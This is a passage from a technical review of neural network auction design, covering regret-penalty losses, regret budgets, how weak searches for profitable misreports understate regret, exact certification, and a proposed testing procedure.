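| β | Reported revenue | Regret | (√P − √R)² | Realised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.2583 | 0.0083 | 0.174 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.3063 | 0.0563 | 0.100 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.067 | 0.25 |

This yardstick correctly ranks the plain posted price first, without any multiplier having to rise first. But it scores the full surcharge at 0.067, although a seller using that surcharge would collect 0.25. The score is a guaranteed minimum, which can be far below what strategic bidders would pay.

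ALGnet's own results look poor by this measure. For one bidder and two items with uniform values, it reported revenue of 0.555 and regret of 0.00055, which together score 0.521. According to Ivanov and colleagues, selling the two items together at a take-it-or-leave-it price earns 0.544 with no regret. That simple auction therefore has a lower loss than the one ALGnet found, so training did not reach the minimum. This may be because the square root makes the loss steep near zero regret, where gradient steps can easily overshoot.

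ALGnet's reported revenue was about the same as RegretNet's. It was 0.001 to 0.026 higher than RegretNet's published figures across five auctions, and in four of the five the difference was smaller than ALGnet's standard deviation over repeated runs. Rahme and colleagues do not claim a significant gain in revenue. ALGnet's advantage is that a designer can move from one auction to another without searching for a new schedule.

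### Several bidders and changing values

The repair does not carry over directly to several bidders, because the seller would have to choose the best menu entry for each of them, and each choice could change the menu that the others face. Rahme and colleagues describe the dominant-strategy version of the result as a major open problem. Other researchers have proved a version for the weaker, Bayesian form of incentive compatibility. With several bidders, ALGnet's loss therefore lacks the guarantee it has with one bidder, though the formula is plausible and worked in experiments.

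A loss without a schedule should be especially useful when a seller has to keep retraining. Rahme and colleagues tested this with one bidder and two items. The bidder's values were uniform on [0,1] at first, and the range gradually widened to [0,2], which raised the best possible revenue from 0.55 to 1.10. They compared ALGnet with a RegretNet trained only on the original values and another that received fresh values throughout. ALGnet approached the optimal auction sooner than either, and it kept adapting as the values grew, unlike the RegretNet trained only on the original values.

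The test favours ALGnet in some respects. Rahme and colleagues wrote the continuously trained RegretNet themselves, because the original paper mentions such a version without giving the algorithm. The change in values was also simple. When every value doubles, the best auction stays the same except that its prices double. A change in which items bidders want, or in the number of bidders, would be harder to adapt to.

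Still, doubling all values shows that RegretNet depends on the units of value. The formula −(√P − √R) ranks auctions the same way in any currency. The version Rahme and colleagues used has an extra R, which makes the ranking depend slightly on the currency, but when regret is a thousandth of revenue, the extra term has little effect on the trade-off between revenue and regret.

### Stating a regret budget

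Ivanov and colleagues leave the choice to the designer, who names a regret budget, the largest acceptable ratio of total regret to revenue. The loss is

loss = −(reported revenue) + γ × (total estimated regret)

and after every update of the network, the multiplier γ changes too:

γ ← max(0, γ + 0.5 × [log(estimated regret / revenue) − log(budget)])

γ rises by about 0.35 when estimated regret is twice the budget and falls by the same amount when regret is half the budget, unless γ reaches zero first. This lets γ recover from an overshoot, which RegretNet's multipliers cannot do. Because the rule uses the ratio of regret to budget, it doesn't depend on the currency. Ivanov and colleagues used the same starting γ and step size in all their experiments.

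The budget starts loose, at 1 per cent of revenue, so that training does not settle early on an auction with little revenue and no regret. It then shrinks by a constant factor until it reaches its final value of 0.1 or 0.01 per cent two-thirds of the way through training. The objective therefore changes during a run, but the designer has chosen where it ends up. The learning curves flatten when the budget stops shrinking, and γ stops rising at about the same time. This was not guaranteed, since the surcharge auction never stopped oscillating under a similar rule with no squared penalty.

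The regret budget cannot be zero, because the update takes its logarithm. The designer can therefore set a very small budget but cannot require the auction to be exactly truthful.

Ivanov and colleagues checked whether three networks kept to their regret budgets. Besides RegretNet, they trained EquivariantNet, which ignores the order of bidders and items, and their own RegretFormer, which also ignores order but uses attention layers. The table gives estimated regret divided by the budget, so 1 means the two are equal. The first number in each cell comes from training, where the search for misreports took 50 steps, and the second from validation, where it took 1,000.

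| Budget | Auction | RegretNet | EquivariantNet | RegretFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 bidder, 2 items | 1.12 / 1.22 | 1.04 / 1.11 | 1.01 / 1.31 |
| 0.001 | 2 bidders, 2 items | 0.97 / 1.24 | 1.41 / 1.82 | 0.89 / 1.19 |
| 0.001 | 2 bidders, 3 items | 1.07 / 1.55 | 1.11 / 1.23 | 1.02 / 1.26 |
| 0.001 | 2 bidders, 5 items | 0.94 / 1.21 | 1.11 / 1.20 | 0.80 / 0.83 |
| 0.001 | 3 bidders, 10 items | 0.89 / 1.09 | 0.90 / 0.87 | 1.03 / 0.88 |
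| 0.0001 | 1 bidder, 2 items | 0.94 / 1.27 | 0.92 / 2.37 | 1.31 / 2.52 |
| 0.0001 | 2 bidders, 2 items | 0.95 / 1.94 | 1.73 / 1.33 | 0.93 / 1.39 |
| 0.0001 | 2 bidders, 3 items | 1.52 / 1.12 | 1.57 / 1.63 | 1.60 / 1.66 |
| 0.0001 | 2 bidders, 5 items | 1.04 / 1.23 | 1.02 / 1.57 | 0.95 / 1.28 |
| 0.0001 | 3 bidders, 10 items | 0.90 / 3.71 | 1.05 / 1.46 | 0.88 / 1.15 |

In training, 24 of the 30 ratios are within 20 per cent of 1, so the update rule does roughly what it should. Under the longer search, 27 of the 30 exceed 1, including all 15 for the tighter budget. The worst case is RegretNet with three bidders and ten items, which appeared to be 10 per cent under budget in training but had 3.71 times the permitted regret under the longer search. Ivanov and colleagues suggest using more search steps during training if time allows.

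### What a budget costs and what it permits

Tightening the budget lowers reported revenue. With three bidders and ten items, RegretFormer's revenue falls 6 per cent, from 6.121 to 5.745, when the budget is cut from 0.001 to 0.0001. Revenue falls further for the other two networks, to 5.02 for RegretNet and 5.12 for EquivariantNet, both below the 5.31 that separate Myerson auctions earn with no regret. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that a classic truthful auction may be the better choice for a seller who cannot tolerate violations.

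How much real revenue the seller gives up is less clear, because a budget limits regret rather than the overstatement of revenue. For one bidder, ALGnet's yardstick connects the two. If reported revenue is P and regret is a fraction r of it, the auction is worth P(1 − √r)². This cannot exceed the revenue of the best truthful auction, so reported revenue is at most 1/(1 − √r)² times that optimum. With a budget of 0.1 per cent, reported revenue can exceed the optimum by up to 6.6 per cent, and with a budget of 0.01 per cent, by up to 2 per cent. Halving the possible overstatement requires cutting the budget to about a quarter.

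Some trained auctions come close to this limit. For one bidder and two items, EquivariantNet's reported revenue with the 0.1 per cent budget was 0.586, which is 6.7 per cent above the optimum of 0.549. Its measured regret was slightly over budget, and the limit at that regret is 7 per cent. Either training produced nearly the most misleading auction possible at that regret, or the search missed some of the regret. With the tighter budget, the same network's reported revenue was 0.548.

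The same limit has not been proved for three bidders. If it holds, RegretFormer's 6.121 could overstate the best truthful revenue by about 6 per cent. That is as large as the drop to 5.745, so the seller may lose little or no revenue by choosing the tighter budget.

This makes a regret budget harder to use as a policy than it first appears. *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* proposes that regulators accept a regret budget in exchange for higher revenue or welfare, and treat truthfulness as something to manage instead of an all-or-nothing requirement. A stated number is easier to debate than a schedule of multipliers. But a regulator who allows regret of 0.1 per cent may think the revenue forecast will be off by at most 0.1 per cent, when the error could be many times larger.

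The budget also applies only to the rules that training produced. In the airport case from *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design*, the network outputs the probability that each airline receives each bundle of take-off and landing slots. The airport has to draw a schedule from these probabilities, and in some draws no airline wins or pays anything. One proposed remedy is to redraw until some airline wins, which raises average revenue from about $390,000 to $536,000. Redrawing also changes the airlines' chances of winning, so it may change what they gain by lying. The paper warns that the low regret measured for the trained network may not carry over to the redrawn version, which needs a separate audit.

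### Weights that add up to one

Pham and colleagues work on auctions in which bidders submit values for bundles of items. They were worried that a large multiplier makes training concentrate on regret and causes numerical trouble. Their loss is

loss = −w₁ log(1 + revenue) + w₂ × regret, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

The logarithm keeps the revenue term from growing too large. The weights still move, and the direction depends on

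log(regret) − log(target) − log(1 + α × revenue)

where α is 0.5 or 1. The procedure smooths this quantity over recent updates and uses the result to adjust w₂. It then applies a tanh function, which keeps w₂ between 0 and 1, and gives the remaining weight to revenue. As with Ivanov and colleagues' budget, the target tightens over the first two-thirds of training, in this case from 0.05 to a final value between 0.0008 and 0.003.

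This constraint stabilises the size of the loss more than it fixes the trade-off. Multiplying both weights by the same number doesn't change which auction is best, so only their ratio matters, and the ratio has no upper limit. At revenue of 1, one unit of regret counts as much as 18 units of revenue when w₂ is 0.9, and as much as 198 when w₂ is 0.99. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint does not directly stop training from overemphasising regret.

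The logarithm complicates the choice further because it makes the price of regret proportional to 1 + revenue. With w₂ at 0.9, an auction with revenue of 11.5 has a price of about 113 instead of 18. Restating values in cents would raise the price again. The regret that the target permits also depends on revenue, because the quantity that drives the weights is zero when regret equals target × (1 + α × revenue). With α = 1 and revenue of 11.5, a target of 0.001 permits regret of 0.0125.

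Pham and colleagues trained two networks with this loss, the fully connected CANet and the attention-based CAFormer. They reported that both earned more revenue than the truthful auctions found by earlier search methods when bundles are worth more or less than the sum of their items. With three items and two bidders with different value distributions, CAFormer earned 6.693, 13 per cent more than the 5.916 of the best such auction, with measured regret of 0.001. With five items and two similar bidders, it earned 7.318 against 7.280, a gain of only 0.5 per cent, with regret of 0.003. Regret of that size could easily account for the smaller gain.

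These results provide little evidence about the effect of the loss itself, because the networks differ from RegretNet in architecture as well as in training, and Pham and colleagues do not compare the same network under two losses. A designer who wants to declare a trade-off in advance has more reason to use Ivanov and colleagues' budget, which is easier to interpret and has a published check on whether training met it.

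### What designers have adopted since

None of these methods has become standard. *Optimal Auction Design in the Joint Advertising* (2025) trains a network called BundleNet to sell advertising slots to pairs of retailers and suppliers, and still raises its multipliers by ρ times regret at fixed intervals. *Hybrid Advertising in the Sponsored Search* (2025) updates its network's multipliers the same way. A RegretNet baseline in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) comes closer to using a budget, making a larger adjustment when a bidder's estimated regret is above 0.0001 and a smaller one when it is below.

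Designers who keep the old loss can use a sensible precaution from the BundleNet experiments. When there is one slot to sell, the optimal revenue is known, and *Optimal Auction Design in the Joint Advertising* highlights the method closest to it instead of the one with the highest revenue. With two retailer-supplier pairs and uniform values, the optimum is 0.525. BundleNet's reported revenue was 0.529, while that of an earlier network, JRegNet, was 0.562 with average regret of only 0.00054. Ranking by revenue would have put JRegNet first, even though its figure was 7 per cent above the optimum.

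### The estimate underneath

All of these methods set a penalty rate or a limit for estimated regret. If the search for misreports misses profitable lies, the designer may be trading revenue against an estimate that is too low. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that underestimating the best misreport may overstate revenue, and *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (2026) finds that several published models have more regret than their developers reported.

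A heavy penalty on regret gives some protection against underestimating it. In the surcharge auction, searching only bids within 0.1 of the true value gave a faulty regret estimate of 0.045, and the full surcharge came out best under a fixed multiplier of 2. With the same estimate, the full surcharge scores 0.160 on ALGnet's yardstick, still below the posted price's 0.25.

But the yardstick also fails when the search is worse. If the search tries only bids within 0.02 of the true value, it finds an average gain of 0.0098, and the full surcharge scores 0.264 and beats the posted price. The surcharge would also pass a regret budget of 3 per cent, although its true regret is a third of reported revenue. During training, a network can lower its estimated regret by removing profitable lies or by making them harder to find, and none of these losses distinguishes between the two.

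Jiang and colleagues compute upper bounds on truthful revenue, which provide a check that doesn't require searching for lies. They also train a network, but they design it so that its output is a valid bound at every stage of training, and poor training only makes the bound looser.

For two bidders and two items, no truthful auction can earn more than 0.892. *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* reports revenue of 1.111, 25 per cent above that limit, with measured regret of 0.008. The result comes from a network called CAGraph, which keeps the logarithm and the moving weights. The paper presents the figure as substantial revenue, despite its own caution about measured regret.

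A result below the limit is harder to judge. CAFormer reported 0.891 for this auction, which is just under the limit but higher than GemNet's 0.876. The difference could be a real improvement or regret that the search did not detect.

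## Measuring regret when the search for profitable lies is imperfect

Estimated regret is the gain from the best lie a search has found, so it can be too low but never too high. Every search error makes the auction look more truthful than it is, so the errors do not cancel out over many bidders.

The surcharge auction with β = 0.6 shows how a search can fall short even on an easy problem. A bidder who values the item at 1 and bids 1 pays 0.6. Lowering her bid lowers the price until the bid reaches 0.833, where she pays the minimum of 0.5, so her regret is 0.1. Gradient ascent moves a trial bid by a step size multiplied by the slope of her utility, which is −0.6 here. If it starts from the truthful bid with a step size of 0.001, each step lowers the bid by 0.0006. After 100 steps the trial bid is 0.94 and the gain is 0.036, about a third of her regret. Finding her full regret takes about 280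 steps at this step size, but only three with a step size of 0.1.

The search can also fail because of its starting bid. Any bid below 0.5 loses, so changing it slightly doesn't change the bidder's payoff. The slope there is zero, and the search doesn't move. If the search starts from a random bid between 0 and 1, it fails half the time, however many steps it takes. With one item, ten random starts solve the problem, because all ten fail only about once in a thousand attempts.

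Random starts help much less when there are many items. Suppose the seller offers ten items under ten separate surcharge rules, and the bidder values each at 1. Her best lie lowers all ten bids and gains her 1.0. A random start leads to this lie only if all ten of its bids are at least 0.5, which happens once in 1,024 attempts. Each lost item costs her 0.4, while each successful lie gains 0.1, so a lie that loses two or more items is not profitable. About 99 per cent of single random starts would find no profitable lie.

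### Four networks and four searches

In January 2026, *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* compared the searches that developers had used to measure regret in four auction networks: RegretNet, ALGnet, RegretFormer and CITransNet. CITransNet takes public information about bidders and items as input, as well as bids. The search settings had little in common.

| Network | Step size | Starting bids | Steps from each start |
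|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.1 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| ALGnet | 0.001 | 300 | 300 |
| RegretFormer | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| CITransNet | 0.001 | 100 | 200 |

In the surcharge example, a search starting from the truthful bid would reach a gain of 0.072 out of a possible 0.1 after 200 steps at CITransNet's step size. ALGnet's 300 steps would be just enough to reach the full gain.

The researchers then measured regret for three of the networks with one another's settings, in the auction with three bidders and ten items. They left out CITransNet because its bidders' values follow a different distribution. The table gives regret in thousandths.

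| Search settings | Regret of RegretNet | Regret of ALGnet | Regret of RegretFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet's | 1.62 | 4.78 | 10.59 |
| ALGnet's | 0.40 | 1.56 | 144.02 |
| RegretFormer's | 1.55 | 3.89 | 5.17 |

RegretFormer's measured regret is 28 times as high under ALGnet's search settings as under its own. But for the other two networks, ALGnet's settings are the weakest of the three, and in RegretNet they find only a quarter of the regret that RegretNet's own settings find. So no single search is the most thorough for every network. Each figure is a lower bound on the true regret, so the highest figure for each network is the most informative, and the lower ones don't contradict it.

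The smaller step size is the likely reason for the figure of 144.02. A search that moves in large steps can jump over a narrow range of profitable bids. The number of starting bids cannot explain the figure, because RegretNet's settings use more starts and yield only 10.59.

For ALGnet the researchers also varied the number of steps while keeping 300 starting bids. Regret is again in thousandths.

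| Steps | 3 bidders, 10 items | 5 bidders, 10 items |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 300 | 1.56 | 2.61 |
| 500 | 3.89 | 4.81 |
| 1,000 | 4.63 | 5.10 |
| 2,000 | 4.67 | 5.16 |

With three bidders, the 300 search steps in ALGnet's own settings find a third of the regret that 2,000 steps find, and 100 steps find 3 per cent. The surcharge search did better in 100 steps, probably because it started from truthful bids. A random bid usually leaves the bidder worse off than a truthful one, so a search that starts from a random bid has to make up that loss before it finds any gain.

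The estimate hardly changes beyond 1,000 steps. Raising the number of starting bids to 1,000 increases the figures slightly, to 4.78 and 5.24. But this search took 216.9 hours for the five-bidder auction, compared with 3 hours for 300 starts of 100 steps. A researcher who wants a quick check after each change to a network will be tempted to use the faster search, even though it finds almost nothing.

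### A floor under the regret

A tester can prove that a search has failed without knowing the true regret. The method in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* considers only lies about one item. Let rgtᵢⱼ be the most that bidder i could gain by changing her bid on item j while leaving her other bids truthful. A lie about one item is still a lie, so

rgtᵢ ≥ the largest rgtᵢⱼ over all items j

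This floor takes little computation. If a bidder can choose among 1,000 bids for each of ten items, there are 10³⁰ possible combinations, far too many to try. Changing one bid at a time leaves only 10,000 lies. A computer can try them all without following gradients, so it cannot get stuck at a local optimum.

For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, the floor on regret was 2.17 thousandths. ALGnet's own search settings gave an estimate of 1.56 thousandths, which must be too low. With five bidders, the floor and the estimate were almost equal, at 2.49 and 2.48 thousandths, so comparing them did not expose the error, although the true regret was at least twice as high. An estimate above the floor can still be wrong.

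The floor can be far below the true regret when a bidder gains by lying about several items at once. In the example with ten surcharge rules, each single lie gains 0.1, so the floor is 0.1 while the true regret is 1.0. Adding the ten gains gives the true regret in this example because the items do not affect one another. The researchers call this sum total item-wise regret and propose it as a quick approximation. For ALGnet with two bidders and two items, it was 0.77 thousandths, compared with 0.72 from an exhaustive search. With three bidders and ten items, it was 6.28 thousandths, compared with about 4.7 from the thorough search.

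Item-wise regret never exceeds the number of items times the true regret, but it can be lower than the true regret. Suppose a seller offers two items together and charges 0.6 times the buyer's higher bid, or 0.5 if that is larger. A buyer who values each item at 1 pays 0.6 if she bids truthfully. Lowering one bid does not help her, because the other still sets the price, but lowering both to 0.8 saves her 0.1. The floor and the item-wise total are both zero, so neither reveals the lie. The conference version of *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, from May 2026, accordingly presents the total as a heuristic, not a strict upper bound.

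### Starting the search in better places

Single-item lies are more useful as starting points. For each item, the researchers search the grid of 1,000 bids for the best lie. They then run gradient ascent from each of these lies on its own and from the bid that combines them all, which makes 11 starts for ten items. If a network needs a wider search, they also start from random bids and from randomly altered copies of the combined lie and the truthful bid.

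In the example with ten surcharge rules, the combined lie is already the best one, so a search that starts from it succeeds immediately. A search that starts from random bids would succeed only if the bid for every item landed in the right half of the range.

The researchers checked this guided search on ALGnet, using auctions small enough to search the grid exhaustively. With two items and one, two or five bidders, the exhaustive search found regrets of 0.28, 0.72 and 0.39 thousandths, and the guided search found 0.28, 0.71 and 0.38. With five bidders, the guided search took 0.15 hours and the exhaustive search took 86. An exhaustive search was impossible for five bidders and ten items. There, the guided search found a regret of 5.25 thousandths in 1.19 hours, while the search that took 216.9 hours found 5.24.

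These results are good evidence that the guided search works for ALGnet. The evidence for RegretFormer is weaker, because the researchers needed 251 starts for ten items and did not report an exhaustive check even for two bidders and two items. That check took 25.5 hours for ALGnet, so it was probably feasible for RegretFormer too. However, a poor search could only have led them to underestimate RegretFormer's regret.

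### The published auctions measured again

The guided search changed the estimates far more for some networks than for others. The next table gives regret in thousandths, first with each network's own search settings and then with the guided search. The percentages after RegretFormer's name are its regret budgets.

| Auction | Network | Own search | Guided search | Ratio | Reported revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
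| 1 bidder, 2 items | RegretNet | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1.0 | 0.553 |
| | ALGnet | 0.27 | 0.28 | 1.0 | 0.545 |
| | RegretFormer, 0.1% | 1.21 | 1.71 | 1.4 | 0.575 |
| | RegretFormer, 0.01% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 2.3 | 0.555 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | RegretNet | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1.0 | 0.878 |
| | ALGnet | 0.71 | 0.72 | 1.0 | 0.880 |
| | RegretFormer, 0.1% | 0.59 | 21.65 | 37 | 0.902 |
| | RegretFormer, 0.01% | 0.04 | 18.31 | 458 | 0.862 |
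| 2 bidders, 5 items | RegretFormer, 0.1% | 1.54 | 42.55 | 28 | 2.46 |
| 3 bidders, 10 items | RegretNet | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.0 | 5.54 |
| | ALGnet | 1.56 | 4.73 | 3.0 | 5.55 |
| | RegretFormer, 0.1% | 5.17 | 365.80 | 71 | 6.18 |
| 5 bidders, 10 items | RegretNet | 4.72 | 5.25 | 1.1 | 6.76 |
| | ALGnet | 2.48 | 5.19 | 2.1 | 6.74 |

RegretNet's measured regret rose by 11 per cent in the largest auction and did not rise in the others. Of the four searches, the one its developers used took the most computation. ALGnet's measured regret changed little in small auctions but doubled or tripled in the large ones. Rahme and colleagues published somewhat higher averages for ALGnet, 1.93 and 3.85 thousandths in the two largest auctions, so the rise over the published figures is smaller than the table shows. CITransNet's regret rose from 0.11 to 0.69 thousandths with two bidders and five items, and from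 0.24 to 4.82 with three bidders and ten items.

RegretFormer's results are on a different scale. Its regret rose 71-fold in the largest auction tested. The January paper described this increase as "over 40 times", which the May version corrected to more than 70. The ratio of 458 for two bidders is less exact because the original estimate of 0.04 is rounded, but the true ratio must be above 400.

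The size of the problem also depends on whether these figures are sums or averages of the bidders' regrets, which is not given in either version. Rahme and colleagues and Ivanov and colleagues both used averages. For three bidders and ten items, Ivanov and colleagues had reported an average of 1.79 thousandths for RegretFormer, equivalent to a total of 5.37, so the re-measured starting figure of 5.17 looks like a total. But for two bidders and two items, the starting figure of 0.59 is much closer to their average of 0.54 than to the total of 1.08.

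RegretFormer's regret of 365.80 thousandths is 5.9 per cent of its revenue if the figure is a total across the three bidders, and 17.8 per cent if it is an average per bidder. The regret budget was 0.1 per cent. Either way, a bidder would have good reason to lie. The highest of three uniform values averages 0.75, so the ten items are worth at most 7.5 to their winners on average. Reported revenue is 6.18, which leaves each truthful bidder an average utility of at most 0.44. Lying would raise that by at least 28 per cent if the regret figure is a total and by at least 83 per cent if it is an average.

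Regret on this scale also makes RegretFormer's revenue harder to interpret. If the one-bidder limit held for three bidders, which nobody has proved, the revenue of an auction that kept to a regret budget of 0.1 per cent could exceed the best truthful revenue by up to 6.6 per cent. At 5.9 per cent regret, it could exceed it by up to 75 per cent. RegretFormer's revenue is about 16 per cent higher than that of separate Myerson auctions (6.18 against 5.31), which is well within that range.

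With two bidders and two items, truthful revenue can be at most 0.892. One of the two RegretFormer auctions had a reported revenue of 0.902, so comparing it with this bound would have shown that the auction was not truthful. The comparison would not have caught the auction with the tighter budget, which had a reported revenue of only 0.862 but nearly as much regret. A good search for profitable lies is therefore still needed when reported revenue is below the bound.

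The re-measurement has weaknesses. It doesn't report how much results vary across repeated training runs, and its revenue figures differ slightly from those that Ivanov and colleagues published, so it probably tested newly trained copies of RegretFormer. For the thorough search with three bidders and ten items, one table gives a running time of 4.26 hours and another gives 47.6. The four researchers had earlier co-written an improved version of ALGnet, so they had some stake in the comparison, although ALGnet did worse than RegretNet in their tests. Nobody appears to have published a reply or an independent replication.

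Still, a weak search cannot overstate regret, because every gain it finds comes from a specific lie that anyone with the network can check. An error in the code or an unlucky training run could explain one extreme result, but would less easily explain large increases in all four RegretFormer auctions with more than one bidder.

### The checks that RegretFormer passed

The search for profitable lies uses gradient ascent through the network being tested, so it may be less effective on one architecture than on another. In 2022, Ivanov and colleagues asked whether RegretFormer earned more than its rivals only because its regret was harder to find, and they devised two tests to check.

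In their first test, Ivanov and colleagues searched for the most profitable lies against RegretNet and EquivariantNet, then tried those lies on RegretFormer. If the borrowed lies had gained more than the lies found by searching against RegretFormer directly, the direct search would have been missing something. With three bidders and ten items, the direct search found an average regret of 0.00222, while the lies borrowed from each of the other networks gave 0.00178. In the other auctions, borrowed lies never did better by more than a standard deviation. Ivanov and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence that the direct search underestimated regret.

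That conclusion was accurate, but the test can easily miss a problem because the borrowed lies were found for a different auction. Suppose a tester checks the surcharge auction at β = 0.6 with lies borrowed from the plain posted price. The search on the posted price starts at a bid of 1, finds a slope of zero and stays there. The borrowed lie is therefore just the truthful bid, which gains nothing in the surcharge auction. The surcharge auction's own search gains 0.036 in 100 steps. This is more than the borrowed lie gains, so the auction passes the test, although its true regret is 0.1.

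The searches for all three networks also had the same weaknesses, because each ran for 1,000 steps with a step size of 0.1. If that step size was too large to find RegretFormer's most profitable lies, borrowing lies from another network's search would not have helped unless that network's best lies happened to be the same.

The test exposed a bad search in another experiment, in which Ivanov and colleagues trained each network to handle ten auction sizes, with two or three bidders and three to seven items. For two bidders and seven items, EquivariantNet's own search found an average regret of 3.56 thousandths, but lies taken from RegretFormer's search gave 19.51 thousandths. EquivariantNet also had the highest average revenue of the three networks, at 2.889, compared with 2.703 for RegretFormer and 2.573 for RegretNet. Ivanov and colleagues discounted EquivariantNet's revenue as unrealistic.

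In the second test, a RegretNet and an EquivariantNet learned to copy RegretFormer's outputs, a technique called distillation. Each copy was trained to match RegretFormer's allocations and payments for true values and for the lies found by searching that copy. If a copy was easier to search than RegretFormer, the best lies found on it might also work on RegretFormer. With three bidders and ten items, lies from the RegretNet copy gave RegretFormer a regret of 0.00258, compared with 0.00238 from searching RegretFormer directly. Lies from the EquivariantNet copy gave 0.00220, compared with 0.00237 from the direct search.

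The copies had far more regret, at 27.13 thousandths for RegretNet and 16.26 for EquivariantNet. Ivanov and colleagues suggested that the copies were stuck in poor solutions or could not represent RegretFormer's auction. The lies that worked on the copies failed on RegretFormer, so the high figures are not evidence that RegretFormer had the same flaw. They do show that the copies were inaccurate for some lies, and so can't be relied on to measure what a bidder could gain from RegretFormer. A copy can match RegretFormer's revenue and still fail to reproduce a narrow range of bids where lying is profitable.

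### Exact regret in small auctions

The strongest check on a search for profitable lies is to compute regret exactly. Curry and colleagues did this in 2020 with a method developed to check image classifiers. A classifier may withstand every small change to a picture that gradient ascent finds and still fail on one that the search missed, so researchers had looked for ways to prove that no harmful change existed. Gradient ascent can likewise miss a profitable lie to an auction network.

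The method relies on ReLUs, network units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network's outputs are linear in the bids, so the best lie is easy to find. An integer program represents each unit's state with a variable that is either 0 or 1. The solver searches the possible patterns, discarding whole groups when it can prove that none contains a better lie than the best found so far. When it finishes, it has found the bidder's true regret for that profile of values.

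RegretNet needed several changes before this would work. Curry and colleagues replaced its smooth output functions with versions that are piecewise linear or can be written as exact constraints. RegretNet also calculates payments by multiplying a fraction by the reported value of the items, which makes the program much harder to solve. With one bidder and two items, each profile took 7.2 seconds on average this way and 0.034 seconds when the network set payments directly. But with direct payments, training could only discourage overcharging, and about 5.5 per cent of profiles still violated individual rationality by small amounts.

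In three networks with one bidder and two items for sale, 1,000 steps of gradient ascent from the truthful bid found 70 to 84 per cent of the certified regret. In three networks with two bidders and two items, the same search found 53 to 68 per cent of each bidder's certified regret.

The two averages came from different samples, 3,000 profiles for gradient ascent and 1,000 others for certification. This is unlikely to explain the gap, because the reported standard deviations imply a sampling error of less than 4 per cent in each certified average, far less than the difference. The certificates are exact for the profiles tested but guarantee nothing about other profiles.

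The certificates also showed that regret can be spread unevenly. In the two-bidder auctions, average regret was between 0.011 and 0.017, but a few profiles had regret of around 0.1. A bidder who knows her own values does not care about the average, so lying is most likely at the high-regret profiles.

The time needed for exact checks grows quickly. With two bidders and three items, each profile took 161 seconds, so Curry and colleagues certified only 250. Certifying 10,000 profiles, as many as the 2026 re-measurement used, would take over 18 days at that speed. Their largest setting had three bidders and three items. RegretFormer would be even harder to certify, because its attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the bids. The modified networks also had higher regret than the original RegretNet, so a seller who wants this kind of proof may have to accept a worse auction.

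### How hidden regret wins comparisons

When auction networks have similar estimated regret, researchers usually compare them by reported revenue. This probably favours networks for which profitable lies are hard to find. That claim is an inference from the results above, and none of these papers tests it directly.

In the surcharge auction, reported revenue is 0.25 plus true regret. Suppose several designers may each choose any surcharge that keeps estimated regret at or below 0.01, but some are better than others at searching for profitable lies.

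| Share of regret the search finds | Highest true regret allowed | Reported revenue | Realised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Half | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| A tenth | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The designer with the worst search ranks first in the comparison, although the seller would collect the same from every design. This can happen without cheating, because researchers who try many architectures and keep the one with the highest measured revenue will tend to keep one whose profitable lies the search misses. The problem spreads if other researchers then build on that architecture.

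This resembles regressional Goodhart, except that testing more bidders would not remove the error, because the search would still miss the same kinds of lies.

The experiments fit this argument reasonably well. RegretFormer had the highest revenue in the largest auction on which all three networks were tested, and also by far the most hidden regret. When Ivanov and colleagues trained networks for ten auction sizes, EquivariantNet had the highest revenue and was the only one to fail the borrowed-lies test. But there are too few networks to establish a pattern, and hidden regret does not always raise revenue. With two bidders and two items, the RegretFormer with the tighter budget had lower reported revenue than RegretNet, 0.862 against 0.878, despite having 70 times as much regret. RegretFormer's attention layers may also give it a real advantage, but the published comparison cannot show how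 much of its lead would remain after a better search for profitable lies.

Practice has been slow to change. In October 2026, *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* still relied on mean regret computed by optimising misreports on validation data.

### A procedure for testing an auction

These results suggest a procedure that a research group could carry out with ordinary computing resources, even for ten items.

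1. Fix the exact rules that bidders will face, including any rounding or redrawing of the network's output. Draw fresh value profiles that played no part in training. Report regret both per bidder and in total, and give the total as a share of revenue.

2. Compute the single-item floor on a grid of bids. For ALGnet this took 0.09 hours with three bidders and ten items, and 0.57 hours with five bidders.

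3. Run gradient ascent from the truthful bid, the best single-item lies, the combined lie, altered copies of these, and random bids. Use both large and small steps, such as 0.1 and 0.001 for values between 0 and 1. For each bidder in each profile, keep the largest gain from any of these searches before taking an average. Picking the search with the highest average would discard profitable lies that only the other searches found.

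4. Double the number of steps and then the number of starts until the estimate stops rising, and publish the intermediate figures. If the final estimate is below the floor, the search has failed.

5. Try the same search on an auction with known regret. Ten separate surcharge auctions with β = 0.6, for example, have an average regret of 0.083 for a bidder with uniform values. It is also worth training a small version of the network and comparing the search with an exhaustive one.

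6. Report the largest gains and the 99th percentile as well as the mean, because a low average can hide a few bidders with strong reasons to lie.

7. When comparing several networks, apply the full set of searches to all of them before ranking them by revenue. Publish the trained networks and the best lies, so that others can check the gains and look for better ones.

The surcharge test in step 5 would catch a search that takes too few steps or starts in the wrong places, but it would miss one that fails only on attention layers, which is why the small version of the network matters. Even a search that passes every step of this procedure gives only a lower bound on regret. A seller who needs a guarantee must use a network small enough to certify or an architecture whose regret is zero by design.

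## Building truthfulness into the mechanism

A designer can avoid searching for profitable lies by considering only rules under which no bidder can gain by lying. By the revelation principle, this restriction does not reduce revenue in theory, but it can in practice. Some networks can represent only some truthful auctions, and the most general method becomes very slow as the number of bidders and items grows.

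### Menus for one bidder

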